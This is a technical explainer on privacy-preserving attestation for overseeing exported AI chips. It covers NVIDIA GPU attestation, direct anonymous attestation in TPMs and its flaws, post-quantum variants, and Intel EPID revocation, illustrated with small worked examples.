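# Privacy-Preserving and Property-Based Attestation for Overseeing AI Chips

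## What an AI chip discloses when it attests

Attestation lets a computing device produce a signed statement about its identity or state that a remote party can check. Manufacturers build it into security modules, phones, processors and, more recently, the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. It usually serves cloud customers who want to confirm that a machine is genuine and runs the expected firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) before they upload confidential data to it.

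Governments are also considering attestation for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that US export controls on AI chips presuppose some way to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its licence does not allow. The controls do not provide a way to do either. Attestation might fill part of that gap, but ordinary attestation reveals more than is needed to check compliance. It identifies the individual chip and its configuration, and the company or country that houses the chip may not want a foreign authority to hold that record. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which a device proves that it meets a rule without revealing anything else. Some of these schemes already run in security modules and other consumer hardware, but none is known to have been deployed to oversee AI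 chips.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. When a device hashes the firmware, software or settings loaded on it, the result is called a measurement. Measurements hide little about what is loaded, because anyone with copies of the manufacturer's firmware releases can hash each release and see which one matches.

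A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature from the secret key and a message, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. Because the same public key checks every signature made with the secret key, it also links all of those signatures to one signer.

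A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, which the key alone does not show. In a certificate chain, the public key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next, starting from a root certificate that the checking party already trusts.

A commitment lets a party fix a number *v* without revealing it. The party picks a long random string *r* and publishes the hash H(*v*, *r*). Later the party can reveal *v* and *r*, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. To substitute a different *v*, the party would have to find a second input with the same hash. The random string keeps *v* hidden when it has few possible values. If an operator published a hash of only the number of chips at a site, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 and see which one matched.

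A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. A simple example is Schnorr's identification protocol, which uses a group of numbers in which raising to a power is easy and undoing it is hard. The prover has a secret *x* and a public key *y* = *g*^*x*. The prover picks a random *k* and sends *t* = *g*^*k*. The verifier replies with a random number *c*, the prover answers *s* = *k* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*s* = *t* · *y*^*c*. A prover who doesn't know *x* can pass only by guessing *c* in advance. An onlooker learns nothing about *x* from the exchange, because anyone can fabricate numbers that pass the check by choosing *s* and *c* first and calculating *t* from them. Direct anonymous attestation is based on a more elaborate proof, in which a chip shows that the manufacturer has certified its key without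 revealing the key.

### Who takes part

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, is an internet standard for attestation messages. It uses three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result.

Chip oversight involves a longer list of roles. The device is the chip, and the manufacturer certifies it as genuine. An operator runs the data centre, and customers rent computing time there. The verifier may be a program on the operator's premises or a service elsewhere. The overseer is a regulator or treaty body that relies on the verifier's findings. The host state is the country where the chip is located. One organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA, for example, makes chips, certifies them and runs a verification service.

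An overseer may want to know whether a chip is genuine, whether it has the required configuration, where it is, and how many such chips there are. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an auditor's check closely resembles the one a customer's software already makes when it connects to a confidential cloud service. This technical similarity is a good reason to build on what exists, but disclosing a chip's identifier to an overseer has greater consequences. An overseer who also holds the manufacturer's sales records can use the identifier to follow the chip from buyer to buyer, whereas a customer renting the chip can do little with it.

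### An ordinary attestation, step by step

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its chips work internally. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the attestation procedure for the H100, a data-centre GPU, by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and verification tools. They studied confidential computing, a mode where the hardware isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the operator cannot read it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the central processor (CPU), and in their setup the verifier runs there too.

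The chain of trust starts at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each chip's fuses and certifies the matching public key. The secret key is unique to the chip and cannot be changed. Each time the chip starts, it authenticates its firmware and combines the fused secret with measurements of some of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A firmware update should therefore produce a new attestation key, but the chip keeps the same identity certificate.

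The verifier first fetches a chain of five certificates. The chip supplies the two lowest, for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three: a provisioner certificate, one for the chip model, and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root it receives with its own trusted copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks every signature in the chain and queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

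The verifier then sends a nonce, a fresh random number, as a challenge, and the chip includes it in the signed report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) also describes for this generation of GPU. Without the nonce, an operator could record one good report and replay it when the chip was no longer in the building. The standard by Lundblade and colleagues requires the nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness.

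The returned report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and the vBIOS, the firmware that initialises the GPU. The verifier uses that block to work out which reference values it needs, downloads them from NVIDIA as signed files, and compares them with the reported measurements one by one. If a measurement matches none of the permitted values, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state. If every measurement matches, the customer can start using the GPU.

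A mismatch does not always mean tampering. NVIDIA explained in an advisory on Hopper chips, which include the H100, that a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel also changes the chip's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so healthy chips fail attestation.

The newer Blackwell generation keeps this arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed quote from an Intel CPU, covering the virtual machine, and a report from the GPU.

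### The fields in the result

The raw certificates and report go to the verifier. What a relying party usually receives is a token, a signed summary in the standard format. These are the main fields for a single GPU in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

| Field | Content | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| `ueid` | Permanent identifier of one chip | Identity |
| `hwmodel`, `oemid` | Chip model; maker of the firmware | Type of hardware |
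| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | Exact version numbers | Configuration |
| `secboot`, `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot and debugging are on | Configuration |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values | Configuration, as success or failure |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` | Identifiers of links to network switches (optional) | Neighbouring hardware |
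| `eat_nonce` | The verifier's random number | Freshness |

NVIDIA's list doesn't explain how the `ueid` is derived. In the standard, Lundblade and colleagues define such an identifier as similar to a serial number, unique across all manufacturers and countries, and do not allow it to change during the device's life. The list has no field for the chip's location or the work it is doing.

### Who learns what

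A chip's owner might want to hide which chip is answering, its exact configuration, its location, and what customers do with it. An ordinary attestation discloses much more about some of these than others.

**Chip identity** is the most exposed detail. The verifier sees it in the certificate chain, the relying party sees it in the token, and the manufacturer tends to see it whoever verifies the chip. NVIDIA states in the privacy notice in its Remote Attestation Service *Introduction* that it collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity and identifying certificates, and that it deletes them once it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. Choosing another company's verifier may not help, since Intel forwards the GPU evidence it receives to NVIDIA's service. Even a verifier on the operator's own premises has to query revocation status, and each query carries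 an identifier for the certificate, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

The standard lets a verifier alter or drop claims before passing them on, so an overseer need not receive the `ueid`. But other claims can also identify the machine. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a joint token for CPU and GPU. The token includes a number that uniquely identifies the physical CPU platform, another for the virtual machine and, optionally, the GPU's public attestation key. Any of these lets a recipient recognise a machine it has seen before, at least for as long as the value stays the same.

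**Configuration** goes to the verifier in full, as 64 records, and to the relying party in a shorter form that still includes exact version numbers. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) describes two risks of disclosing such details. An attacker can use version numbers to choose which known vulnerabilities to try, and a distinctive combination of settings can work as a fingerprint, identifying a device even though no single value is unique. The memory repairs suggest how this could happen even among chips of the same model running the same firmware, though it is unclear how many chips they would distinguish. Ounsworth and Tschofenig propose that a relying party receive only a verdict such as "baseline satisfied", but they concede that the verifier will generally still need the details, so somebody has to be trusted with them. Property-based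 attestation takes the idea of a verdict further by proving that a configuration has a stated property without disclosing the configuration.

NVIDIA's tokens do not report a chip's **site**, although the standard allows a device to report its GPS position. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's mechanism does not address where a machine physically is. The owner's privacy is still limited, because the query travels over a network and the IP address often points to an operator and a region. The switches that connect GPUs also attest. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a unique identifier for each switch and, optionally, its links to GPUs, so someone who collected these claims over time could work out which chips are side by side. For the overseer, the lack of location data is a defect, and proposals to fix it with timed replies from landmark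 servers raise their own privacy questions.

**Customer activity** is mostly not disclosed. The H100 attests to its boot code, its firmware and its confidential mode. To get evidence about particular training runs and chat sessions, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, had to write software inside the virtual machine that measured the inputs and outputs separately. The CPU's half of a joint attestation reveals more, because it includes a measurement of the virtual machine's contents at startup, and a verifier who knows the usual software images could recognise one. An overseer would probably learn more about customer activity from the operator's business records. Ansari lists chip-hours, networking layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data cloud companies already log for billing and fraud detection.

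### Ten thousand chips

A made-up case helps to compare the schemes. A manufacturer exports 10,000 chips of one model to one country, under a licence that requires them to stay there and run approved firmware. Four sites hold 8,000, 1,000, 600 and 400 of the chips.

If the overseer demands an ordinary attestation from every chip and receives the raw evidence, it gets 10,000 identity certificates and 640,000 measurement records. It can confirm that each chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, and it can count the chips because no two share an identity. The disadvantage for the owner is that the overseer also gets a permanent register of every chip, which it can match against sales records and any later attestation it sees.

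Suppose someone moves the 400 chips at the smallest site to another country. If the chips stop attesting, the overseer counts 9,600 identities and can tell which chips are missing, but not whether they are stolen, broken or switched off. If they keep attesting, all 10,000 reports still pass, because nothing in a report is tied to a location.

With anonymous signatures, each chip would prove only that it belonged to the exported batch. Its anonymity set, the group of devices that could have produced a given message, would number 10,000, or 400 if an observer knew that the message came from the smallest site. The overseer would lose both the register and the count. If the 400 chips were gone and no longer answering, the operator could have 400 of the chips at the largest site answer twice, and the overseer would receive 10,000 valid signatures from 9,600 chips.

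## Anonymous signatures in the Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most business PCs. It stores secret keys and signs statements about the software that the PC has started. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, encountered the privacy problem of attestation in the early 2000s. Every TPM has its own certified key pair, the endorsement key. If the TPM signed with that key, any verifier could recognise the PC again, and two verifiers could pool what they knew about its owner.

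Giving every TPM the same secret key would hide which one had signed. But if someone extracted that key from one TPM and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real TPMs from fake ones (Camenisch, 2004, *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*).

The group's first solution was a go-between called a privacy certification authority. The TPM made a fresh key pair and sent the public key to the authority, using its endorsement key to show that the request was genuine. The authority checked the endorsement key against its list of valid TPMs and issued a certificate for the new key, which the TPM then showed to the verifier. The verifier learned only that some genuine TPM held the key, but the authority could link every transaction to a particular TPM. If the authority colluded with a verifier, or its records leaked, the verifier could identify the TPM too. The authority also had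 to be online for every transaction. Camenisch thought the need to trust the authority was a worse defect than the need to keep it online, since it was unclear who would provide such a service. NVIDIA is in a similar position today, because checking one of its GPUs normally sends an identifier to the company's servers.

In 2004 Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which removes the go-between from the transactions. An issuer certifies each TPM once, and the TPM can then prove to any verifier that it holds a certificate without showing which one. The Trusted Computing Group included DAA in version 1.2 of its standard that year and moved to faster elliptic-curve versions in TPM 2.0. Billions of devices now support DAA, but far fewer seem to use it. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) cites estimates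 that over 500 million computers contained a version 1.2 TPM and that owners had switched on only 5% of them.

### The chip's calculation

In TPM 2.0, the chip's part of DAA is Schnorr's protocol with one change. The chip's secret key is *tsk*, its public key is *g*^*tsk*, and its first message, the commitment, is *g*^*r* for a random *r*. The chip answers the challenge *c* with the response *s* = *r* + *c*·*tsk*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*s* = *g*^*r* · (*g*^*tsk*)^*c*.

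The chip, rather than the verifier, now determines *c* by hashing the commitment together with the message. The signer cannot predict the hash and so cannot prepare a commitment to suit it. The hash also ties the signature to the message.

For an example with small numbers, suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, and *g* = 2. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are remainders after division by 11. Let *tsk* = 7. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. If *r* = 3, the commitment is 2^3 = 8. If the hash gives *c* = 5, the response is 3 + 5·7 = 38, which leaves 5. The verifier computes 2^5 = 32 and 8·13^5. Both leave 9, so the signature passes.

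The chip must never use the same *r* twice. If it also used *r* = 3 to answer the challenge *c* = 6, the response would be 45, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. Raising the challenge by 1 would therefore change the response from 5 to 1, an increase of 7 modulo 11, which is the secret key. To prevent this, a TPM deletes each *r* after one signature.

The chip can also compute a pseudonym, H(basename)^*tsk*, where H turns the basename into a member of the same group of numbers. If one basename hashes to 3, the chip's pseudonym is 3^7, which leaves 2. If another hashes to 4, the pseudonym is 4^7, which leaves 8. The chip will always produce 2 under the first basename, so a verifier can recognise it there, but nothing visible connects 2 with 8. (With numbers this small anyone could find *tsk* by trying all 11 possibilities. Real schemes have around 2^256.)

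The chip has to show that it used its real key for the pseudonym, so it makes a second commitment with the same *r*, here 3^3 = 27, which leaves 4. The verifier checks the same response, *s* = 5, against both commitments. For the second, 3^5 and 4·2^5 both leave 13. Since *s* passes both checks, the chip must have used the same *tsk* for the public key and the pseudonym.

The choice of basename determines how many of a TPM's signatures a verifier can link. A TPM that picks a new random base each time is fully anonymous, while a permanent basename gives it a permanent pseudonym. The original proposal derived the base from the verifier's name. Camenisch objected that this made DAA less private than using the old authority, which could issue a new certificate for every transaction. He showed how a TPM could exchange a DAA signature for a single-use anonymous certificate, so that a service could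 limit how often each TPM used it without building a profile. An overseer could use pseudonyms to count chips.

### Joining, signing and verifying

Anyone could invent a secret key and pass the checks above, so the chip also has to prove that the issuer certified its key. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives two ways to do this. The simpler one works as follows, if we ignore a share of the key that the host computer adds.

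**Setup.** The issuer picks two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and publishes a public key calculated from them.

**Joining.** The issuer sends the TPM a random number, which both hash to get a base *B*. The TPM returns *D* = *B*^*tsk* and proves, with the double check just described, that *D* uses the same *tsk* as its public key. The endorsement key shows that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM. The issuer then calculates *A* = *B*^(1/*y*) and *C* = (*A*·*D*)^*x*. The four numbers (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) are the TPM's credential. The issuer has certified *tsk* without seeing it, and nobody without *x* and *y* can produce a valid credential for a new key.

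In the small example, let *x* = 2, *y* = 4 and *B* = 6. The TPM returns *D* = 6^7 mod 23 = 3. The issuer computes *A* = 9 and *C* = 16, so the credential (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) is (9, 6, 16, 3).

**Signing.** These four numbers would identify the TPM to verifiers, so the host raises all four to the same random power, which changes every number but keeps the relations between them. With the power 3, the credential becomes (16, 9, 2, 4). The second number is still the first raised to *y*, the third is still the product of the first and fourth raised to *x*, and the fourth is still the second raised to *tsk*. The TPM and the host then prove that the *tsk* linking the second and fourth numbers is the same *tsk* used in the pseudonym.

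**Verifying.** The verifier checks that proof and also has to confirm the two relations that involve *x* and *y*, which it does not know. Real schemes use elliptic curves with a pairing, a function that lets anyone compare two exponents without learning them. If the issuer has published *h*^*y*, where *h* is a fixed point, then pairing *A* with *h*^*y* gives the same result as pairing *B* with *h* exactly when *B* = *A*^*y*. A similar check covers *C*. (The numbers modulo 23 have no useful pairing, so the small example cannot show this step.)

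The 2004 scheme followed the same pattern with different mathematics. The TPM masked its secret with a random value and sent the result to the issuer, which returned a root that only someone who knew the factors of a very large number could calculate.

### Guarantees and assumptions

DAA is **unforgeable**, meaning that nobody can produce a valid signature without a certified TPM. An attacker who has broken into *n* certified TPMs can make at most *n* signatures under one basename that don't link to each other. This guarantee depends on an honest issuer, since a dishonest one could certify keys that belong to no TPM. DAA also prevents anyone from framing an honest TPM by making a signature that links to one of the TPM's own. In the 2017 version, this holds even if the issuer is corrupt.

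The **anonymity** guarantee is that nobody can tell whether signatures under two different basenames came from the same TPM, not even the issuer, which knew the TPM's identity when it issued the credential. The guarantee holds only if the host is honest. Camenisch (2007) notes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that all of a TPM's messages pass through its host, so a corrupt host can attach an identifier to each one.

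These guarantees rest on several assumptions. The discrete logarithm problem must be hard, meaning that nobody can work out *tsk* from *g*^*tsk*. Anonymity needs the stronger decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, that someone who sees *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* cannot tell *g*^(*ab*) from a random member of the group. The credential needs a separate assumption, that seeing many credentials doesn't help anyone make a new one. The proofs also treat the hash function as perfectly random, which real hash functions only approximate.

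DAA is complicated enough that experts have made mistakes with it. Smyth and colleagues checked the 2004 scheme with an automated tool and found a flaw that let an eavesdropper violate a user's privacy. They fixed it and showed that the new version met their definition of privacy.

### The flaws in TPM 2.0

Camenisch and colleagues examined two further problems, this time in the TPM 2.0 commands for DAA. Other researchers had already noticed both, but their fixes introduced new problems.

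One problem was an error in the published security proof, which was supposed to show that a host cannot sign a message without the TPM's approval. Proofs of this kind use a simulated TPM that answers without knowing *tsk*. It chooses *s* and *c* first, calculates the commitment from them, and then sets the hash of the message and commitment to *c*. An attacker who could forge signatures against this simulation could also solve the discrete logarithm problem. But TPM 2.0 let a host request hashes of many messages with the same commitment before choosing which one to have signed. The simulation can prepare for only one of them, so with *n* messages it guesses correctly with a probability of only 1/*n*, and the proof fails. This left the scheme without a valid proof that signatures could not be forged, although it did not give anyone a way to forge them.

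Mixing a new random number into the challenge during signing fixes the proof. In an earlier repair by Xi and colleagues, the TPM chose this number. Since the number appears in the signature, a tampered TPM could have secretly encoded its identity there. Camenisch and colleagues instead have the TPM commit to its number before the host supplies another, and the signature uses a combination of the two that neither side can control.

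The other problem was that the TPM leaked information about the key. The host could give the TPM any base and use its answers to calculate that base raised to *tsk*. Cryptographers call this a static Diffie-Hellman oracle. In the small example, a host that submits 2 obtains 13. If it then submits 13, it obtains 9, which is 2^(7·7), and if it submits 9, it obtains 4, which is 2^(7·7·7). A very long chain of such answers makes *tsk* easier to find. On one common type of 256-bit curve, it could reduce the security from 128 bits to 85. An attacker would then need about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, or roughly nine trillion times fewer.

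The leak also let an attacker undermine anonymity with only a few queries. Someone who took over a host could submit the bases from old anonymous signatures to its TPM and learn which of those signatures the TPM had made. With AI chips, an intruder or inspector who controlled one server could have checked which reports in an anonymous archive came from it.

The repair makes the TPM accept a piece of text and hash it into a base itself, instead of accepting a base from the host. The host has no practical way to find a text that hashes to the number it wants. This change is also why the base *B* in the joining step comes from a hash. In older versions of that scheme, the issuer chose the base, which would not work with the repaired commands.

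Even after the repair, past signatures stay anonymous only if they were made without a basename. Anyone who later controls the chip can make it sign again under an old basename and compare the pseudonyms. If an overseer used basenames to count chips, someone who seized a chip could therefore match it to the overseer's old records.

Camenisch and colleagues also split the secret key between the TPM and the host, so that a tampered TPM cannot by itself reveal the platform's identity. When they published, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the others.

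### Quantum-resistant versions

Chen, Hough and El Kassem write in *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* that every deployed DAA scheme depends on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers or calculating discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could do both, which would allow forgery. It would also undo the anonymity of old signatures, since anyone who recovered *tsk* from a stored signature could calculate the public key that the chip showed the issuer when it joined. A host state worried about what an overseer might learn in twenty years would therefore have reason to care now.

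Most of the proposed replacements rely on lattice problems, in which the hard part is finding solutions made of small numbers. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, by El Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, describes one such scheme. The TPM picks a list of small secret values, multiplies it by a public list and sends the result to the issuer. The issuer uses its private key to find a second list of small values which, when also multiplied by a public list and added to the TPM's result, gives a fixed public target. To sign, the TPM and host prove that they know small values that produce this target. The pseudonym is H(basename)·*x* + *e*, where *x* is one of the secrets and *e* is a small random error. Because of the error, two pseudonyms from the same TPM and basename differ slightly, so the verifier links them by checking that the difference is small.

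The main difficulty has been the size of the signatures. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, by Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, described a scheme with signatures of about 2 megabytes, over 1,000 times larger than those in use. Chen, Hough and El Kassem reduced this to 38 kilobytes. If each of the 10,000 exported chips in the earlier example signed once, the signatures would take up about 20 gigabytes with the first scheme and 380 megabytes with the second, which is very little for a data centre.

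*Hash-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2023) presents a scheme built from a modified version of SPHINCS+, a signature method that relies only on hash functions. In earlier quantum-resistant schemes, proving that a device is not on a revocation list takes more work as the list grows. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) try to reduce that work in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*. Work on vehicle networks suggests that lattice schemes are still awkward to use. Agustina, Ramli and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight post-quantum anonymous attestation framework for traceable and comprehensive privacy preservation*, list signature size, traceability and integration as problems with an existing lattice scheme.

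### What an AI chip would need

How DAA would carry over from PCs to AI chips is a matter of inference.

The manufacturer is the obvious issuer, since it already certifies an identity key in each chip. That key could take the place of the endorsement key when the chip joins. A separate organisation could also be the issuer. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), allows both arrangements. The issuer uses one key pair for a group of devices, and the group's public key replaces their individual certificates. The draft leaves open how the group is defined, but requires it to be large enough to keep its members anonymous.

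For the 10,000 exported chips, the issuer could create one group per export licence. It could also use a larger group and write the licence into each credential as an attribute, and the chip could then reveal only that attribute. One of the two schemes by Camenisch and colleagues supports this, and they give the manufacturer, model and expiry date as examples of attributes. Each attribute a chip reveals shrinks its anonymity set.

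An overseer would have to trust the issuer not to certify keys that belong to no chip. Ordinary attestation requires similar trust in the manufacturer, but it reveals each chip's identity, which the overseer can compare with sales records or use to look for that chip at a site. Anonymous signatures hide the identity, so the overseer could not make either check.

DAA also hides only the signer, not the signed content. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that the content not identify the device, and suggest property-based attestation for cases where it would. An H100's 64 measurement records might identify the chip, because repairs to its memory change some of them.

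The IETF draft, which is not a finished standard, explains how DAA fits the existing roles in attestation and adds a new role, the issuer. Birkholz and colleagues published the latest version on 2 March 2026, and it expired on 3 September while in working-group last call, the final round of comments before a group passes a document on. IETF drafts expire after six months unless updated, so the expiry doesn't mean the group rejected it. DAA software already exists for PCs, including an open-source library for TPM 2.0 that the draft describes as ready for production.

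The chip and the server's main processor would probably divide the work as a TPM and its host do in a PC. The chip would keep *tsk* and calculate the commitments, the pseudonym and the response. The main processor would store the credential, randomise it and assemble the signature. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* that designers of DAA for PCs try to keep the TPM's share small because it has much less computing power than its host. The part of a GPU that guards the keys may also have limited computing power, even though the GPU as a whole has plenty.

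The need for an honest host is less of a problem for oversight because the operator controls the server and is usually the party that wants to stay anonymous. It therefore has little reason to attach identifiers to its own messages. A dishonest operator still could not forge a signature, since protection against forgery does not depend on the host.

It is unclear whether this would require new silicon. The chip's share of the computation involves only hashing and ordinary elliptic-curve arithmetic, without pairings, so a firmware update might be enough. That depends on whether the firmware can use a secret key that the driver cannot read, and on whether the hardware can produce anything other than standard signatures. NVIDIA has not published enough about its chips' internals to settle either question.

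The designer must also choose how to derive *tsk*. If it depended on firmware measurements, as the H100's attestation key does, every firmware update would give the chip a new pseudonym and require it to join again. An operator might then switch between two firmware versions to make one chip appear to be two, unless the issuer withdrew the old credential. Deriving *tsk* only from the secret in the chip's fuses would prevent this, but if a faulty firmware version leaked the key, no update could replace it.

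If firmware is enough, chips already in data centres could join remotely, because the issuer could authenticate them with the identity keys they received at the factory.

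## Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID: revocation and withdrawal

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is Intel's version of direct anonymous attestation. Intel used it in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs a program inside an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. The processor signs a statement about the enclave with its EPID key, so a remote service can check the enclave before sending it a secret. Intel explained in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) that it set up a free attestation service because it had noticed a lack of services for general attestation with TPMs, and that it chose EPID to protect users' privacy. All of Intel's consumer processors with SGX supported EPID, so anonymous attestation was available on millions of machines.

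*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) extended DAA mainly by adding ways to revoke a chip even when only the thief has its key. Under the original scheme, verifiers could reject a stolen key if the thief published it. They could also block the key's pseudonym if they always used the same basename, but then they could link all of a user's visits. Brickell and Li decided against giving an authority a special key that identifies the maker of any signature, because the authority could then trace people without their knowledge.

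### Ways to revoke a chip

If someone extracts a chip's key and publishes it, a revocation manager adds the key to a list. Every EPID signature contains a base *B* and the pseudonym *K* = *B*^*tsk*, where *tsk* is the chip's key. The verifier raises *B* to each listed key and rejects the signature if a result equals *K*, which requires no extra work from the chip. Anyone can run the same check on old signatures, so publishing the key also identifies every signature the chip has ever made. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, intended this as a penalty. For an AI chip, this could penalize an operator whose chip's key was stolen.

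If a thief keeps a stolen key private, the revocation manager has no key to add to its list. A verifier can still block the chip's pseudonym under its own basename by comparing each new pseudonym with those it has blocked. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't help other verifiers, and if the basename includes the date, the block stops working the next day. Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of its documentation for programmers, recommends this method for a verifier that distrusts a device but lacks the evidence to ask the issuer to revoke it.

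Signature-based revocation works with every verifier. The revocation manager lists the base and pseudonym from one suspect signature, and from then on every chip that signs must also prove that its own key, *tsk*, did not produce the listed pseudonym. To do this, the chip raises the listed base and pseudonym to the same random power *x*. It then raises the base's result to *tsk* and shows that this differs from the pseudonym's result. The random power hides the chip's own pseudonym under the listed base, which would otherwise link all its signatures.

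In the small example from the previous section, with remainders after division by 23, the chip has *tsk* = 7. Suppose the list contains the base 3 and the pseudonym 13, made by a chip whose key is 5. With *x* = 4, the first chip computes 3^4, which leaves 12, and 13^4, which leaves 18. It then computes 12^7, which leaves 16 rather than 18, so it did not make the listed signature. The chip with key 5 would compute 12^5, get 18, and fail. The signer also proves that it used the same *x* for both the base and the pseudonym, and the same *tsk* as in its signature. The signer picks a new *x* each time, which gives new numbers, so the proofs do not link its signatures.

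The revocation manager needs only one signature from the stolen key and a reason to distrust the key. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, gives the example of a device that registers a login key with a bank by signing it. If the secret half of that login key later turns up in malware, somebody has evidently broken into the device, and the revocation manager can add the registration signature to the revocation list.

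The 2007 scheme also allows revocation without any signature of this kind. When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a pseudonym under the issuer's own basename, which the issuer records. To revoke the chip, the issuer passes this pseudonym to the revocation manager, and every chip that signs afterwards has to prove that the pseudonym isn't its own. Brickell and Li left this method out of their later, pairing-based version, but their slides include a variant for identity cards, in which a government puts a wanted person's joining pseudonym on a watch list.

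Finally, the issuer can revoke a whole group by withdrawing the group's public key. Intel expected to do this rarely, for example after a manufacturing defect, a critical vulnerability or a leak of the issuer's own secret key. It would also revoke a group whose signature list had made signing too slow by growing too long, and then provide a replacement.

A chip checks the lists before it signs and can stop if it is on one. Brickell and Li point out that this lets owners find out about a revocation, and that an owner whose chip is not listed knows that nobody is tracing it. But an overseer that knew which machine it was talking to could abuse the lists to identify the source of an old anonymous signature, by listing the signature and seeing which machine stopped answering. The chips accept only lists that the revocation manager has signed, so operators of AI chips would care a great deal about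 who held that role.

### The cost of long lists

Suppose the list contains 500 signatures and the 10,000 exported chips from the earlier example attest every hour. The chips would produce 240,000 signatures a day, each with 500 proofs, for a daily total of 120 million proofs.

In the pairing-based version, each proof takes three exponentiations for the chip and two for the verifier, or 600 million a day in total. Brickell and Li note that batching the proofs reduces this to two for the chip and one for the verifier, or 360 million a day. By comparison, a list of 500 published keys would require 120 million exponentiations a day from the verifier and none from the chips.

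A data centre could manage these totals. The slides by Brickell and Li give a time of under 10 milliseconds per listed signature. At 10 milliseconds, each chip would spend 5 seconds of every hour on the proofs. If checking a proof took as long as producing it, 14 processors running continuously could check the proofs from all 10,000 chips. Storage would be manageable too. In the 2007 construction, each listed signature adds four numbers to every new signature. At 32 bytes per number, about the size in the elliptic-curve version, each new signature would grow by 64 kilobytes and the day's total by about 15 gigabytes.

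The part of a GPU that protects its keys could be the bottleneck. If it were a hundred times slower than the processor behind the 10-millisecond estimate, the work would take more than eight minutes of every hour. Chips can do almost all of this work before they have the message to sign, which would shorten the wait for an answer but not reduce the total work.

Brickell and Li suggest two ways to keep the list short. The first is to use smaller groups. With ten groups of 1,000 chips and the 500 revocations spread evenly, each group's list would have 50 entries instead of 500, and the daily total would fall to 12 million proofs. But the verifier learns which group a chip belongs to, so the anonymity set shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000. The second is to start a new group once the list reaches some limit, such as 2% of the members. Each chip proves to the issuer that it belongs to the old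 group and is not on the list, then receives a credential for the new group. A list of 500 in a group of 10,000 is 5%, so under a 2% limit the issuer should already have replaced the group.

EPID's design assumes that revocation is rare, because extracting a key from hardware is difficult. Export enforcement might need much longer revocation lists, since a single smuggling case can involve hundreds of chips.

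### Credentials that expire

An issuer could avoid revocation lists by giving each chip a credential that lasts, say, one day. It would revoke a chip by declining to renew the credential. The closest equivalent in EPID is the move to a new group, when the issuer can refuse chips that are on a list.

In the example, daily renewal would mean 10,000 joining sessions instead of 120 million proofs, and verifiers would need only the current date and the issuer's public key. Revocation would take up to a day. If the issuer failed or went offline for more than a day, every compliant chip would stop passing too.

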